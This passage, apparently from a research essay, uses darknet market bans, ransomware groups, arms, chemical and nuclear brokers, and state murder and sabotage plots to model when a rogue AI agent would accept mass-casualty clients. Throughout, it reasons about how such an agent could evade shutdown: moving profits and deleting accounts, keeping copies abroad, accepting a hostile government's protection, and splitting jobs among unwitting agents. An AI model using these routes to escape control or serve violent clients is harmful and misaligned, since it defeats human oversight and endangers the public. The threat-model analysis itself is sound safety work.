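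### Whether the bans reduced the trade

Fentanyl remained on sale after the delistings. Broadhurst, Ball and Trivedi (2020), in *Fentanyl availability on darknet markets*, examined several popular markets between 2 January and 27 March 2019. They counted 1,118 listings for fentanyl and its chemical relatives, from 303 vendors with a total stock of between 27 and 39 kilograms. These made up only 0.9% of all drug listings. If vendors had sold the entire stock at the average fentanyl price of A$99 per gram, they would have earned less than A$4 million. At Silk Road's average commission of about 7.4%, the operators of all these markets together would have made less than A$300,000. An operator could refuse such a small trade and lose little income. The survey covers only the months after the delistings, though, so it can't show how much fentanyl the bans had removed.

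A larger study by the same group covers most of 2019. For Broadhurst, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, researchers at the Australian National University collected listings 251 times over 352 days. They began with eight markets and eventually covered 12. They tracked how many opioids were on sale, what they cost and where vendors went when a market closed. A summary by the Australian Institute of Criminology, which commissioned the study, describes three closures:

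| Market | How it closed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dream | Its operators closed it voluntarily | Vendors spread to other markets, and total opioid listings increased |
| Wall Street, which had most of the fentanyl listings | Police takedown | Vendors moved their listings elsewhere |
| Berlusconi, which had grown after the other closures | Police takedown | Total opioid listings fell significantly |

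Market closures, especially police seizures, reduced the availability of fentanyl in particular and raised opioid prices, but most of these effects were short-lived. The Institute concluded that police need to sustain enforcement, because total listings fell clearly only after several large markets had closed.

The 2021 study measured closures, and a ban on one product is probably even easier to get round than a closure. A vendor can keep selling permitted drugs in the old market and move only the fentanyl, as PYMNTS expected Hansa's vendors to do. Wall Street may have had a large share of the listings because bans elsewhere pushed fentanyl into fewer markets, but it could also have gained that share by being popular. Roderic Broadhurst, the study's lead author, told The Area News, an Australian newspaper, that markets regulated their own products to avoid attention, but that some of the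 bans were temporary.

The operator of a darknet market also can't easily tell what is in a package. In November 2023 an undercover agent bought tablets on Incognito Market that the vendor had described as oxycodone, a prescription painkiller. They were fentanyl, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency. An AI agent would face a similar problem with a client who lies about the purpose of a job.

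Archetyp, a market that police closed in June 2025, is the best recent evidence on whether markets have to refuse fentanyl. It had about 3,200 vendors and more than 600,000 users, who traded at least €250 million worth of drugs. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, described it as "one of the only platforms to allow the sale of fentanyl" in *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025). But Archetyp banned weapons, stolen data and fraud tools, according to the security company SOCRadar. O'Brien's observation that markets refuse weapons and fentanyl together therefore no longer held for one of the largest markets in the world.

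Eurojust's wording suggests that most markets still refused fentanyl in 2025, which is some evidence that the bans of the late 2010s became a lasting norm. But Archetyp survived for more than five years while allowing fentanyl sales, much longer than Agora had. Although one market could have been lucky, or careful in other ways, Archetyp's survival does show that selling fentanyl didn't bring rapid closure. A market that accepts what others refuse also faces less competition for those customers, so each additional ban makes the banned goods more profitable for the markets that still sell them.

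Closing Archetyp hardly interrupted its vendors. They reappeared on forums within hours and began moving to the markets Abacus and TorZon, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*. Goods that many markets prohibit had also kept reaching buyers. In May 2025, a month before Archetyp closed, police in ten countries finished RapTor, an operation against darknet trade. *Major Darknet Market Drug Networks Dismantled in Global Operation RapTor* (Apostol, 2025) reports 270 arrests and the seizure of more than 180 firearms and 144 kilograms of fentanyl or drugs containing it.

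Investigators can pursue a market's money long after the market closes. In May 2026, about seven years after Dream closed voluntarily, US authorities charged a German citizen with laundering funds linked to it (DEA, *German Citizen Charged with Laundering Funds Linked to Prominent Darknet Marketplace*, 2026). A person who leaves the business therefore still risks prison. An AI agent that has moved its profits and deleted its old accounts may have less to fear from being discovered years later, unless investigators can still find the agent itself.

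### Vendors who sold to killers

Some vendors supplied killers despite the risk. On 22 July 2016 an 18-year-old shot nine people dead at a Munich shopping centre and then killed himself. He had bought his pistol from a man he met through a German darknet forum. Investigators posing as customers caught the seller a few weeks later. In January 2018 a Munich court sentenced him to seven years in prison for negligent homicide and weapons offences. Lawyers for some of the victims' families argued that the seller had known about the plan, but the court did not convict him of aiding murder.

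In the court's view, the Munich seller would sell to anyone who paid. He could supply the gun without supporting a massacre or even knowing of one. In December 2018, a court in Karlsruhe also sentenced the forum's operator to six years in prison for aiding illegal arms sales and for negligent homicide, although he hadn't sold the weapon himself. If other operators had expected such a sentence, avoiding it would have mattered much more to them than the commissions they would lose by banning guns.

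Jesse Korff came closer to knowingly accepting such a client. Korff, a 19-year-old in Florida, sold lethal toxins through Black Market Reloaded, a rival of Silk Road. A sting led to his arrest in January 2014, and he pleaded guilty to producing and selling toxins and to conspiring to kill a person abroad. He admitted supplying a customer in London who wanted to poison her mother. The mother survived, and a London jury acquitted the daughter of attempted murder. In 2015, a US federal court sentenced Korff to 110 months in prison.

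Korff's plea shows that a vendor can know about a planned murder and still sell for an ordinary retail profit. The intended victim was one person, so the case doesn't show whether he would have helped with a massacre, which would probably have brought a much larger search. It is also weak evidence of how many vendors would do the same, because police and court records include sellers who accepted and were caught but rarely those who ignored a would-be killer's message.

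### Ransomware groups before and after enforcement

Ransomware groups have gone through the same cycle of setting rules and making exceptions, and one publicly dropped its rules after police acted against it. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many groups work much like darknet markets. The operators provide the software, partners called affiliates break into victims' computers, and the two share the ransom. An affiliate that attacks a hospital or a fuel supply can therefore draw police attention to everyone else who uses the software.

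In May 2021, an affiliate of the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. DarkSide announced that it wanted only money, not trouble for society, and promised to check its affiliates' targets in future. Within about a week it said it had lost control of its servers and was closing. Two leading Russian-language crime forums, XSS and Exploit, then banned advertisements for ransomware. The administrator of XSS complained that ransomware had brought too much publicity.

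Like Agora, the forums had plenty of other business to protect, and ransomware had become the part most likely to attract the police. Their bans had limited effect, because groups went on recruiting in vaguer terms or moved to other forums. BlackMatter, a successor to DarkSide, promised to leave hospitals and critical infrastructure alone, but in September 2021 it attacked a large farming cooperative in Iowa that handles grain and animal feed. A group gives up nothing by making such a promise publicly, and affiliates who earn most of each ransom have good reason to interpret it loosely.

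ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, had links to the same criminals, according to the FBI. Its rules banned attacks on hospitals, though affiliates didn't always obey. In early 2023 the group attacked a hospital network in Pennsylvania and published photographs of cancer patients when the network refused to pay. In December 2023 the FBI announced that it had broken into ALPHV's systems, seized several of its websites and offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims. But it had not arrested the leaders, who briefly regained control of one of the sites and announced that affiliates could now attack hospitals and nuclear power plants.

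In February 2024 the FBI and two other US agencies warned that healthcare had become the most common target among the nearly 70 victims whose data ALPHV had leaked since mid-December, and that this was probably because of the leaders' announcement. The same month, an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments and prescriptions for much of the US health system. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country had trouble getting paid, and the parent company paid a ransom of about $22 million. ALPHV then shut down, apparently keeping the affiliate's share.

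Something like the acceptance rule could explain this. Before December, attacking hospitals risked bringing in the FBI and endangering the group's future income. Once the FBI was inside its systems, the group had less future income to protect and perhaps little reason to fear more attention. Keeping the affiliate's money also makes sense for operators who don't expect to need affiliates again. In the terms of Lessing's work on drug cartels, the group no longer got any leniency for sparing hospitals.

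The leaders may instead have wanted revenge, or they may have needed to attract affiliates who no longer trusted them. They also offered affiliates a larger share of the ransoms, which fits the second explanation. The group had attacked hospitals before, so the FBI's operation didn't create its willingness to do so. Still, the sequence points to a risk in trying to shut down rogue agents and only partly succeeding. An agent that loses most of its servers and customers but keeps its skills has less reason than before to refuse a mass-casualty client.

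ALPHV kept one restriction, which barred affiliates from attacking targets in Russia and other former Soviet countries. The Russian authorities have often tolerated ransomware groups that attack only foreigners, and the leaders could have lost their safe haven if affiliates had broken this rule. The FBI had already done much of what it could do to the leaders from abroad, but the Russian police could still have arrested them.

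## Brokers and suppliers who served violent clients

Silk Road's operators would have earned about $61 from the sale of an expensive pistol, so banning guns cost them little. A rogue agent's choice would be closer to that of a broker who deals directly with a violent client and can earn a great deal from one contract. Monzer al-Kassar and Viktor Bout agreed to supply arms, Frans van Anraat supplied chemicals, and A. Q. Khan and Takeshi Ebisawa offered nuclear goods. Van Anraat's case is the only one of these in which a court found that the buyer went on to kill people with what the seller had supplied.

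### Arms for supposed guerrillas

In 2005 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began a sting against al-Kassar, an arms dealer living in Spain. An informant spent several months in Lebanon winning the trust of Tareq al Ghazi, a longtime associate of al-Kassar. The informant began with a seemingly lawful sale to Nicaragua, using a fake end-user certificate, the document in which a government confirms that it is the final buyer of a weapon. He waited until February 2007 to introduce two men who claimed to represent the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation.

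Verrilli, Breuer and Murray write in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government's answer to a later appeal, that al-Kassar agreed to sell 7,900 assault rifles, two million rounds of ammunition and about 4,000 grenades for between €6 million and €8 million. He also offered to send 1,000 of his own men.

There is little doubt that al-Kassar knew what the weapons were for. In *United States v. Al Kassar*, Jacobs (2011), the chief judge of the appeals court, writes that the two men wanted them for use against the US military in Colombia, and that the negotiators discussed this at length. Al-Kassar then agreed to add anti-aircraft missiles and, according to evidence at his trial, explained how they could shoot down American helicopters. He had received €100,000 and $135,000 by the time Spanish police arrested him at Madrid airport in June 2007, with fake end-user certificates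 in his possession. A US court sentenced him to 30 years in prison. Al Ghazi and Luis Felipe Moreno Godoy, who managed al-Kassar's money, got 25 years each.

Al Ghazi admitted to DEA agents that he knew the FARC planned to kill Americans, and that he had helped because he expected a commission of €125,000. That was only about 2% of the price of the first order, or €5,000 for each year of his 25-year sentence. If he valued a year of freedom at €50,000, the commission was worth the risk only if he thought his chance of such a sentence was below 10%.

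At trial the defendants argued that they had never intended to complete the deal. But al-Kassar and Godoy had already visited arms factories in Bulgaria and Romania and arranged a meeting with the captain of a cargo ship, which suggests that they did intend to complete it.

The government also says that al-Kassar had illegally supplied weapons since the 1970s to factions in eight countries, including known terrorist organisations. If true, this is better evidence than the sting, because the customers were real. However, the claim comes from a report prepared for his sentencing, and the jury convicted him only over the supposed FARC deal. A Spanish court had acquitted him in 1995 of supplying weapons for the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*.

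The DEA used almost the same story on Bout, a Russian who had bought military cargo planes after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its informants reached him through a former colleague and met him in Bangkok in March 2008. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International Arms Dealer Viktor Bout Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court* (2012) reports that he agreed to sell them 700 to 800 anti-aircraft missiles, more than 20,000 rifles and five tons of explosives, together worth millions of dollars. The informants told him that the FARC would use the weapons to attack American helicopters. He replied that "we have the same enemy" and offered to provide trainers. *United States v. Viktor Bout*, a summary by the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC), reports that in the recorded conversations he repeatedly supported the plan to kill American pilots.

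A jury convicted Bout in 2011. His defence argued that the sting was a provocation and that he had never intended to harm Americans, according to the International Crimes Database's *United States of America v. Viktor Bout*. The judge, Shira Scheindlin, sentenced him to 25 years, the legal minimum, and ordered him to forfeit $15 million. CBS News reported her saying that without the sting, "there is no reason to believe Bout would ever have committed the charged crimes".

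Bout agreed when such a customer approached him, though she may well have been right that he would never have gone looking for one. A real client would presumably also be the one to approach a rogue agent.

UN experts had earlier accused Bout of breaking arms embargoes on Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the US government imposed sanctions on him over arms trafficking in Liberia. These accusations are more relevant to mass killing than the FARC deal because those wars killed a great many people. No court has convicted him over these accusations.

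Both stings are imperfect evidence about rogue agents. The supposed buyers wanted to kill soldiers and pilots in a guerrilla war, and someone willing to arm one side might still refuse to help massacre civilians. The sellers may also have had political motives. Jacobs accepts that the undercover team tempted al-Kassar's group with "money and political ideology", and Bout said he had been fighting the United States for ten to fifteen years. A salesman may say such things to please a customer, but if either man meant what he said, he would have taken the job for less money than an agent with no interest in the cause.

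### Chemicals for Iraq

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of a chemical with ordinary industrial uses in the 1980s. Saddam Hussein's government turned it into mustard gas, which Iraqi forces used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. Their attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988, with several chemical agents, killed thousands of civilians.

In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut it to 16.5 years in 2009 because the proceedings had taken so long. The appeal judges found that he had known what Iraq was making and that Iraq would use it in the ordinary course of events. Both lower courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence didn't establish that he knew of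 an intention to destroy the Kurds as a group.

This is the clearest of the five cases of knowing acceptance. The client was real, people died, and the judges thought the supplier had acted for profit. He seems to have felt little responsibility. In an interview before his arrest, he said the pictures from Halabja had shocked him, but that he had not given the order for the attack.

Dutch police arrested van Anraat in December 2004, more than 16 years after the attack on Halabja. Italian police had arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he went free and fled to Iraq, where he lived until the invasion of 2003. Such a delay would weaken deterrence even more for a rogue agent than for a person. An agent with a 1% monthly risk of shutdown has only about a 13% chance of still running after 200 months, so it would give little weight to a punishment that far off.

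### Nuclear goods

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who led much of Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran the largest known private trade in nuclear equipment. From the late 1980s, he and his partners supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with designs or parts for the machines that enrich uranium. Libya reportedly paid about $100 million and also received weapon design documents, so Khan knew that at least one customer wanted a bomb. He may have told himself that nobody would die, since a government may want a nuclear weapon mainly to deter its enemies. None of these customers has used one against anyone.

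The trade collapsed in October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. He spent five years under house arrest, later withdrew his confession, and died in 2021 without standing trial over the sales. Musharraf's government said Khan had acted without its approval. Many outside analysts doubt he could have exported so much without the army's help. If he had that help, he was at times closer to an official than to a profit-seeker.

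Some of the people who worked for A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network apparently knew nothing about its purpose. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, and the Malaysian police concluded that the company had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. No single part looked suspicious. A client who wants help from rogue agents could divide the work in a similar way, so that none of the agents would need to know what it was for.

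Ebisawa is a different kind of seller because he brought up the nuclear material himself. US prosecutors describe him as a leader in the yakuza, Japan's organised crime groups. The DEA had been investigating him over drugs and weapons since 2019. In early 2020, according to the US Department of Justice's *Japanese Yakuza Leader Pleads Guilty To Nuclear Materials Trafficking*, he told an undercover agent he had a large quantity of nuclear material to sell. He kept asking until the agent agreed to put him in touch with a buyer, who posed as an Iranian general with a nuclear weapons programme. Ebisawa then offered the buyer plutonium, which he said would be "better" than uranium for nuclear weapons.

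The material came from the leader of an insurgent group in Myanmar, and Ebisawa proposed the sale partly to pay for that group's weapons. The prosecutor Jay Clayton, in HSToday's *Japanese National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, says that Ebisawa also hoped to profit himself. An associate claimed that the insurgents had more than 100 kilograms of a uranium compound, but this was unrefined and a long way from a bomb. A US laboratory found weapons-grade plutonium in the samples, though only in detectable quantities. Jiji Press' *Japanese Crime Group Exec Sentenced to 20 Years in U.S* reports that it isn't clear how he obtained the material. He may have offered far more than he could deliver.

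Ebisawa pleaded guilty to six charges in January 2025. CBS News' *U.S. court convicts Japanese mafia leader for conspiring to traffic nuclear material* reports that in March 2026 a New York court sentenced him to 20 years.

The penalties in his case are a good example of weak marginal deterrence. The two nuclear charges carried maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years, while each of the two charges of conspiring to import drugs carried 10 years to life. He was already arranging shipments of heroin by the hundred kilograms, so offering plutonium to a foreign weapons programme added little to his possible sentence. He may still have had reason to expect authorities to search harder for him, but that apparently didn't stop him.

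### Which of the sellers' advantages an agent would have

These sellers had several things in common that made a dangerous sale easier to contemplate or safer to carry out.

| Seller | Distance from the killing | Legal cover | Enforcement | Official tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Kassar | Buyers would fight in Colombia | Fake end-user certificates | US suspicion for some 30 years before his arrest | Claimed contacts with Spanish intelligence |
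| Bout | Buyers would fight in Colombia | Export licences from unfinished legal deals | Sanctions and UN accusations, but no earlier conviction for arms dealing | Russian support after his arrest |
| Van Anraat | Iraq made and used the gas | A chemical with ordinary uses | Arrested in 1989 but soon free | Refuge in Iraq |
| Khan | Customers had to build the weapons | Orders that looked like ordinary engineering | About 15 years of sales | A pardon |
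| Ebisawa | Buyer had to build the weapons | None apparent | Under investigation throughout | None apparent |

A rogue agent would be further removed from the violence than any of them. It might write software or translate documents for people who plan an attack that others carry out. Distance probably made it easier for van Anraat to say that he had not given the order. An agent that cares only about money has no guilt to avoid, but distance could still help it because investigators would have to follow a longer chain of people and payments, which lowers d in the acceptance rule.

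Legal cover is harder to judge. Bout told the supposed FARC buyers he could use export licences from legal deals that had never gone ahead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Trader Viktor Bout Convicted*. After his arrest, he also objected that Russia did not prohibit business with the FARC, Courthouse News reports. An agent has no nationality and can't hold an export licence unless it finds a person or company to act for it. But most of the work it could sell needs no licence, and some of it, such as translation, looks much the same whether the customer is a publisher or a terrorist group.

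The penalty when a deal goes wrong also depends heavily on which law the seller broke. In August 2026 a court in Brooklyn sentenced Manfred Gruber, an Italian, to 18 months for conspiring to export American-made ammunition in violation of export controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arms Dealer Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Export American Made Ammunition* (2026) links the ammunition to Russia's war against Ukraine. Bout's missiles were for an imaginary customer and harmed nobody, yet he received 25 years, the minimum sentence for conspiring to acquire and export anti-aircraft missiles. These differences would not matter to a rogue AI agent if governments deleted every such agent they found.

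Enforcement against these sellers was slow partly because they were hard to approach. The DEA took about two years to arrest al-Kassar and needed the help of one of his friends. Police could much more easily test an agent that takes work from strangers online, though it might be harder to find afterwards.

Unlike Bout, a rogue AI agent would also have no country of its own. Bout returned to Russia in December 2022 in exchange for the American basketball player Brittney Griner, and won a seat in a regional assembly the next year. In August 2024 he met representatives of Yemen's Houthi movement in Moscow to discuss $10 million worth of automatic weapons, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. These people didn't know whether the Kremlin had ordered the talks or only allowed them, according to To Vima's *Putin's Merchant of Death Is Back in the Arms Business*, which carried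 the report. Bout's lawyer declined to discuss whether the meeting took place. Western officials said in Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Viktor Bout Is Trying to Sell Weapons to the Houthis* that the two sides had not completed a deal or transferred any arms.

Bout hasn't suffered politically at home. Ynet's *Ten shades of Putin* (2026) lists him as a candidate in September's election for Russia's national parliament, and Lidovky.cz's *Z amerického vězení až do ruské Dumy*, a Czech opinion piece, reports that he now has a seat. If the reports about the Houthis are true, his 12 years in American custody don't seem to have discouraged him much. He has protection that al-Kassar lost when Spain agreed to extradite him. A rogue agent could count on such protection only if some government found the agent useful.

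### Offers that nobody reported

These cases cannot show how common such sellers are, because brokers and darknet vendors who refuse rarely leave a record. Suppose ten sellers are known to have accepted a mass-casualty client. The list of convictions would look the same whether clients had approached 20 sellers and half accepted, or had approached 2,000 and one in 200 accepted.

Former US intelligence officials have reported that associates of Osama bin Laden asked Khan's network for help and that it turned them down, for reasons that remain unclear. If this is true, Khan, who sold to three governments, refused to help a terrorist group. He may have found bin Laden repellent, or he may have thought that al-Qaeda would attract far more enforcement attention than Libya.

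Another difficulty with the stings is that the DEA invented the customer and kept up the pretence for months. Al Ghazi hesitated somewhat, and Jacobs thought it might have been "a close call" whether the defendants, especially Al Ghazi, were already inclined to commit such a crime. Without the DEA, these men might have gone on selling to customers who said less about their plans. Ebisawa's offer is better evidence of willingness because he made it before there was any buyer. But he made it to a man he believed was a trafficker, and he might never have found a real Iranian general.

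Court records are also biased in the opposite direction, because they cover only the sellers who got caught, who were probably less careful or less lucky than the rest. A supplier who served a violent client once and then retired may never appear in any record. Nobody knows whether unrecorded refusals outnumber undetected sales, but they easily could, because an approach that ends in a refusal takes so little effort.

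### The survey of Russian scientists

A survey can avoid part of this problem because it includes both people who would accept and people who would refuse. After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of scientists with knowledge useful for weapons fell into poverty, and Western governments feared that some would sell what they knew. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

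If the 602 had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points either way. It is much less certain what the answers mean. Someone who would consider a job might not take it, and a chemist could work in Syria without going near a weapon. Some respondents may have hidden their willingness from an interviewer, while others may have casually agreed to something they would never do. The respondents also weren't all weapons designers. Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, surveyed weapons designers in Russia's closed nuclear cities and found that about 14% wanted to work abroad and about 6% were interested in going to any country, no matter which.

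Ball and Gerber also found that scientists with Western research grants were less likely to say they would consider such work, but Russian grants made no such difference. The Western result somewhat supports the idea that honest income gives people something to protect, as continuation value does for an agent. It isn't conclusive, because scientists who win Western grants may already have had better prospects or more sympathy for the West. If income alone explained the result, Russian grants should also have had some effect, unless they were too small to matter.

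Few Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to work for foreign weapons programmes. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped several dozen missile specialists, some with their families, from flying to North Korea, though accounts differ on the number. Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons centre, went to Iran in the 1990s. International inspectors later suspected that his expertise had helped Iran's weapons research, but he said he had worked only on making tiny industrial diamonds. There were probably others, including some who gave advice without leaving home.

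Still, if a fifth of the tens of thousands of people with relevant knowledge had gone, foreign intelligence services would almost certainly have noticed. Russian border controls and Western aid explain some of the gap between what scientists said and what they did, as do family ties, language barriers, and the unpleasantness of living under Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong Il. An agent would face few of these obstacles and could take the job without relocating, so its stated willingness might predict its behavior better than a physicist's did.

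### Why organised criminals often avoid terrorists

A criminal organisation usually needs a working economy to exploit and police it can bribe, and a terrorist campaign threatens both. In *Terrorism, Crime, and Transformation*, Dishman (2001) argued that criminal and terrorist groups therefore have little interest in lasting alliances. When one needs the other's skills, it tends to develop them itself. For instance, terrorists start trafficking drugs instead of hiring traffickers.

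This fits the acceptance rule well. An established mafia has a high continuation value, which it puts at risk by working with a group that intelligence services are hunting and that may contain informants. But some criminals would also refuse out of loyalty to their country, relatives or neighbours, even if helping were safe. Only the self-interest argument applies to rogue AI agents, and only to those with a good business to lose.

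The main reply is that someone who refuses an alliance can still make single deals. Makarenko (2004), in *The Crime–Terror Continuum*, put organised crime at one end of a scale and terrorism at the other, with a midpoint where the two converge in a single group. She placed alliances well short of that point, and allowed that they may last for only one deal. Someone may sell a terrorist group forged passports or passage across a border without sharing any of its aims. The FARC itself dealt with drug traffickers for decades. According to Verrilli and colleagues, Al-Kassar's group believed that the money for the weapons came from drug sales, and pressed for more of it.

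Dishman later revised his argument in *The Leaderless Nexus* (2005), where he wrote that as criminal and terrorist organisations broke up into loose networks, their junior members became freer to make deals that their leaders would have forbidden. A member who keeps the whole payment and bears only a small part of the damage has less reason to refuse a terrorist customer than a boss who worries about the whole organisation.

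The Madrid train bombings of March 2004, which killed 191 people, fit this later argument. The bombers got their explosives from José Emilio Suárez Trashorras, a former miner and small-time drug dealer in northern Spain. He had no long-established arms business, and he supplied stolen dynamite largely in exchange for hashish. A Spanish court convicted him as a necessary accomplice in the murders and imposed a nominal sentence of more than 34,000 years.

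In March 1993 members of a large Bombay smuggling syndicate helped to plant a series of bombs that killed 257 people. They appear to have acted in revenge for the killing of Muslims in riots a few months earlier, and the syndicate later split, partly along religious lines. The case is weak evidence about what criminals will do for a fee, but it shows that having a profitable business to protect doesn't always deter them from mass murder.

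Personal ties probably mattered in Madrid too. The bomber who arranged the exchange was himself a drug dealer who had turned to extremism, so he could approach Trashorras as one criminal to another. Basra, Neumann and Brunner (2016) found in *Criminal Pasts, Terrorist Futures* that many recent European jihadists came from the same neighbourhoods and prisons as ordinary criminals. A rogue agent has no such ties, and a terrorist would have to trust it with the plan before it could knowingly accept. But it also has no boss to forbid the deal, and if it is barely covering its costs, it is more like Trashorras than like the head of a mafia.

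## Governments as customers and protectors

A terrorist group can offer a rogue agent only money or goods, but a government can also offer protection. It can let the agent run on servers inside its borders, ignore foreign requests to shut the agent down, and keep its own police away. According to Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), some states already give human criminals a safe haven in exchange for services.

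### Protection in the acceptance rule

A safe haven lowers s, the chance that pursuers manage to shut the agent down after tracing a job to it. It also lowers h, the agent's monthly chance of shutdown for any reason, which makes all of its later business worth more. The agent can therefore count protection as part of the fee. If V is its continuation value when it refuses, V′ its continuation value under protection and s′ the reduced value of s, it accepts when

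F − C + (1 − d × s′) × V′ > V

Without protection V′ equals V and s′ equals s, which gives the original acceptance rule.

In the earlier example, the agent with a 1% monthly shutdown risk turned down $2 million because it expected to lose $3 million. Suppose a government offers to halve the monthly risk to 0.5% and to cut s from 0.5 to 0.1. If the agent trusts this offer, V′ is $40 million and it expects to keep 97% of that, or $38.8 million, compared with $20 million if it refuses. It would therefore do the job for no fee and pay the $200,000 of costs itself.

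However, the agent would then depend on one patron, who could delete it, empty its wallet or trade it to another government. Let b be the monthly chance of such a betrayal. V′ then falls to π / (0.005 + b), and the lowest fee the agent would accept goes up:

| Monthly risk of betrayal, b | Value under protection, V′ | Lowest fee, agent with a 1% risk now | Lowest fee, agent with a 10% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
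| 0% | $40 million | none | none |
| 0.5% | $20 million | $0.8 million | none |
| 1.5% | $10 million | $10.5 million | none |
| 9.5% | $2 million | $18.3 million | $0.3 million |

The agent with a 1% risk would want $3.2 million to do the same job without protection. It would rather work for a stranger at that price than accept protection from a patron with a 1.5% monthly risk of betraying it. The agent with a 10% risk has so little to lose that almost any patron improves its prospects. If governments hunt every rogue agent hard, whatever it does, they make a hostile government's offer of shelter more attractive.

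Protection also makes it harder for the agent to refuse later requests. Suppose the agent with a 10% risk steals some data in return for a haven with a 1.5% risk of betrayal. Its future business is now worth $10 million instead of $2 million. If the patron later asks for help with a massacre and threatens to expel it, refusing would cost it $8 million, so the patron wouldn't need to offer a fee.

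A patron that hosts the agent can read its memory, copy its files and rewrite its instructions. An agent controlled this way is no longer rogue, and what it would have chosen on its own hardly matters.

Human criminals have had good reason to fear betrayal by governments. Sudan sheltered Carlos the Jackal, a Venezuelan militant who had worked with the support of several governments, and then let French agents take him to Paris in 1994. In January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested members of the ransomware group REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. An AI agent could protect itself by keeping a copy in another country, though a government that wants a job kept secret would try to prevent this.

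### Two plots to kill Masih Alinejad

The clearest figures on what governments pay come from two attempts to kill Masih Alinejad, an Iranian-American journalist in New York who campaigns against Iran's head-covering laws. Iranian plots to kidnap her failed in 2020 and 2021. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Two Russian Mob Leaders Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison For Murder-For-Hire* (2025), Iran's Revolutionary Guard then offered Rafat Amirov, a leader in an Azerbaijani faction of the Russian mafia, $500,000 to murder her. Amirov and his associate Polad Omarov had $30,000 of an advance delivered to Khalid Mehdiyev, a member of the group who lived near New York. Mehdiyev bought an assault rifle and spent days watching her home. In July 2022 police stopped his car after a traffic violation and found the rifle, loaded.

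A New York court convicted Amirov and Omarov in March 2025 and sentenced each to 25 years that October. Mehdiyev pleaded guilty to attempted murder. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that Iran calls the allegations baseless.

Mehdiyev, who took the greatest risk, had received 6% of the sum on offer, although he may have expected more after the killing. An agent that dealt directly with the Revolutionary Guard could keep the whole fee, if the Guard let it. But after Mehdiyev's arrest the Guard demanded its money back, and Omarov threatened to kill Mehdiyev's mother and brother unless she found Mehdiyev. The acceptance rule treats a fee as safe once the client has paid it. That assumption is doubtful if the client is a government, and more doubtful if the same government hosts the agent's wallet.

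The Guard tried again in 2024. *Brooklyn Man Sentenced To 15 Years In Prison For Murder-For-Hire Plot* (2026), from the same prosecutors, describes how the Guard's contact, Farhad Shakeri, offered $100,000 to Carlisle Rivera, a convicted murderer whom Shakeri had met in a New York prison. Rivera and a friend bought a gun and looked for Alinejad for months. Rivera complained in a voice message that she was "hard to catch". Police arrested him that November, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in January 2026.

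Shakeri was living in Iran at the time of the plot and is still at large, so Iran seems to have been a safe haven for him. But prosecutors also list Iran as Amirov's home, and he is in an American prison.

All of these men knew they were taking part in a murder. But their cases are weak evidence about sellers in general, because the Guard approached a mafia leader and Shakeri picked a man who had already killed.

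### The parcels of July 2024

In July 2024 four parcels with hidden incendiary devices left Lithuania for addresses in Britain and Poland. One caught fire at Leipzig airport, one in a warehouse in Birmingham and one in a lorry near Warsaw. Polish investigators seized the fourth intact. The Leipzig parcel was about to go onto a cargo plane. A security director at the courier DHL testified that the plane was due to leave at 5.30 and the device went off at 5.43, according to Jauns.lv's *DHL direktors*. Lithuanian prosecutors put the damage in the three countries at just under €600,000.

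Lithuanian investigators attribute the parcels to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. They believe the GRU wanted to cause explosions on cargo flights to the United States, Andrius Sytas of Reuters reported. Russia has repeatedly denied involvement in sabotage in Europe.

Eurojust's *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports 22 suspects, many of them short of money. Recruiters found them through an online messaging service, divided the work among them and often paid in cryptocurrency. Jauns.lv's *Lietuvā tiesās piecas personas par sprādzienbīstamiem sūtījumiem uz Lielbritāniju un Poliju* says the organisers split the tasks so that some participants wouldn't know the real purpose.

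Ten men are on trial in Vilnius and Warsaw, and all deny knowingly working for Russian intelligence, according to UA.News' *Lithuania and Poland try 10 suspects in GRU sabotage cases*. Prosecutors accuse one of them, a 63-year-old Ukrainian named Vasyl Kovach, of carrying the disguised devices from Riga to Vilnius. He says he did not know what was in the packages.

The defendants have an obvious reason to say this. But if even some of them are telling the truth, the organisers got what they needed from people who hadn't knowingly accepted the job, much as Khan's network did when it ordered centrifuge parts. A government that split a job among several rogue agents would save the extra fee an informed agent might demand and have less to fear if one of them talked.

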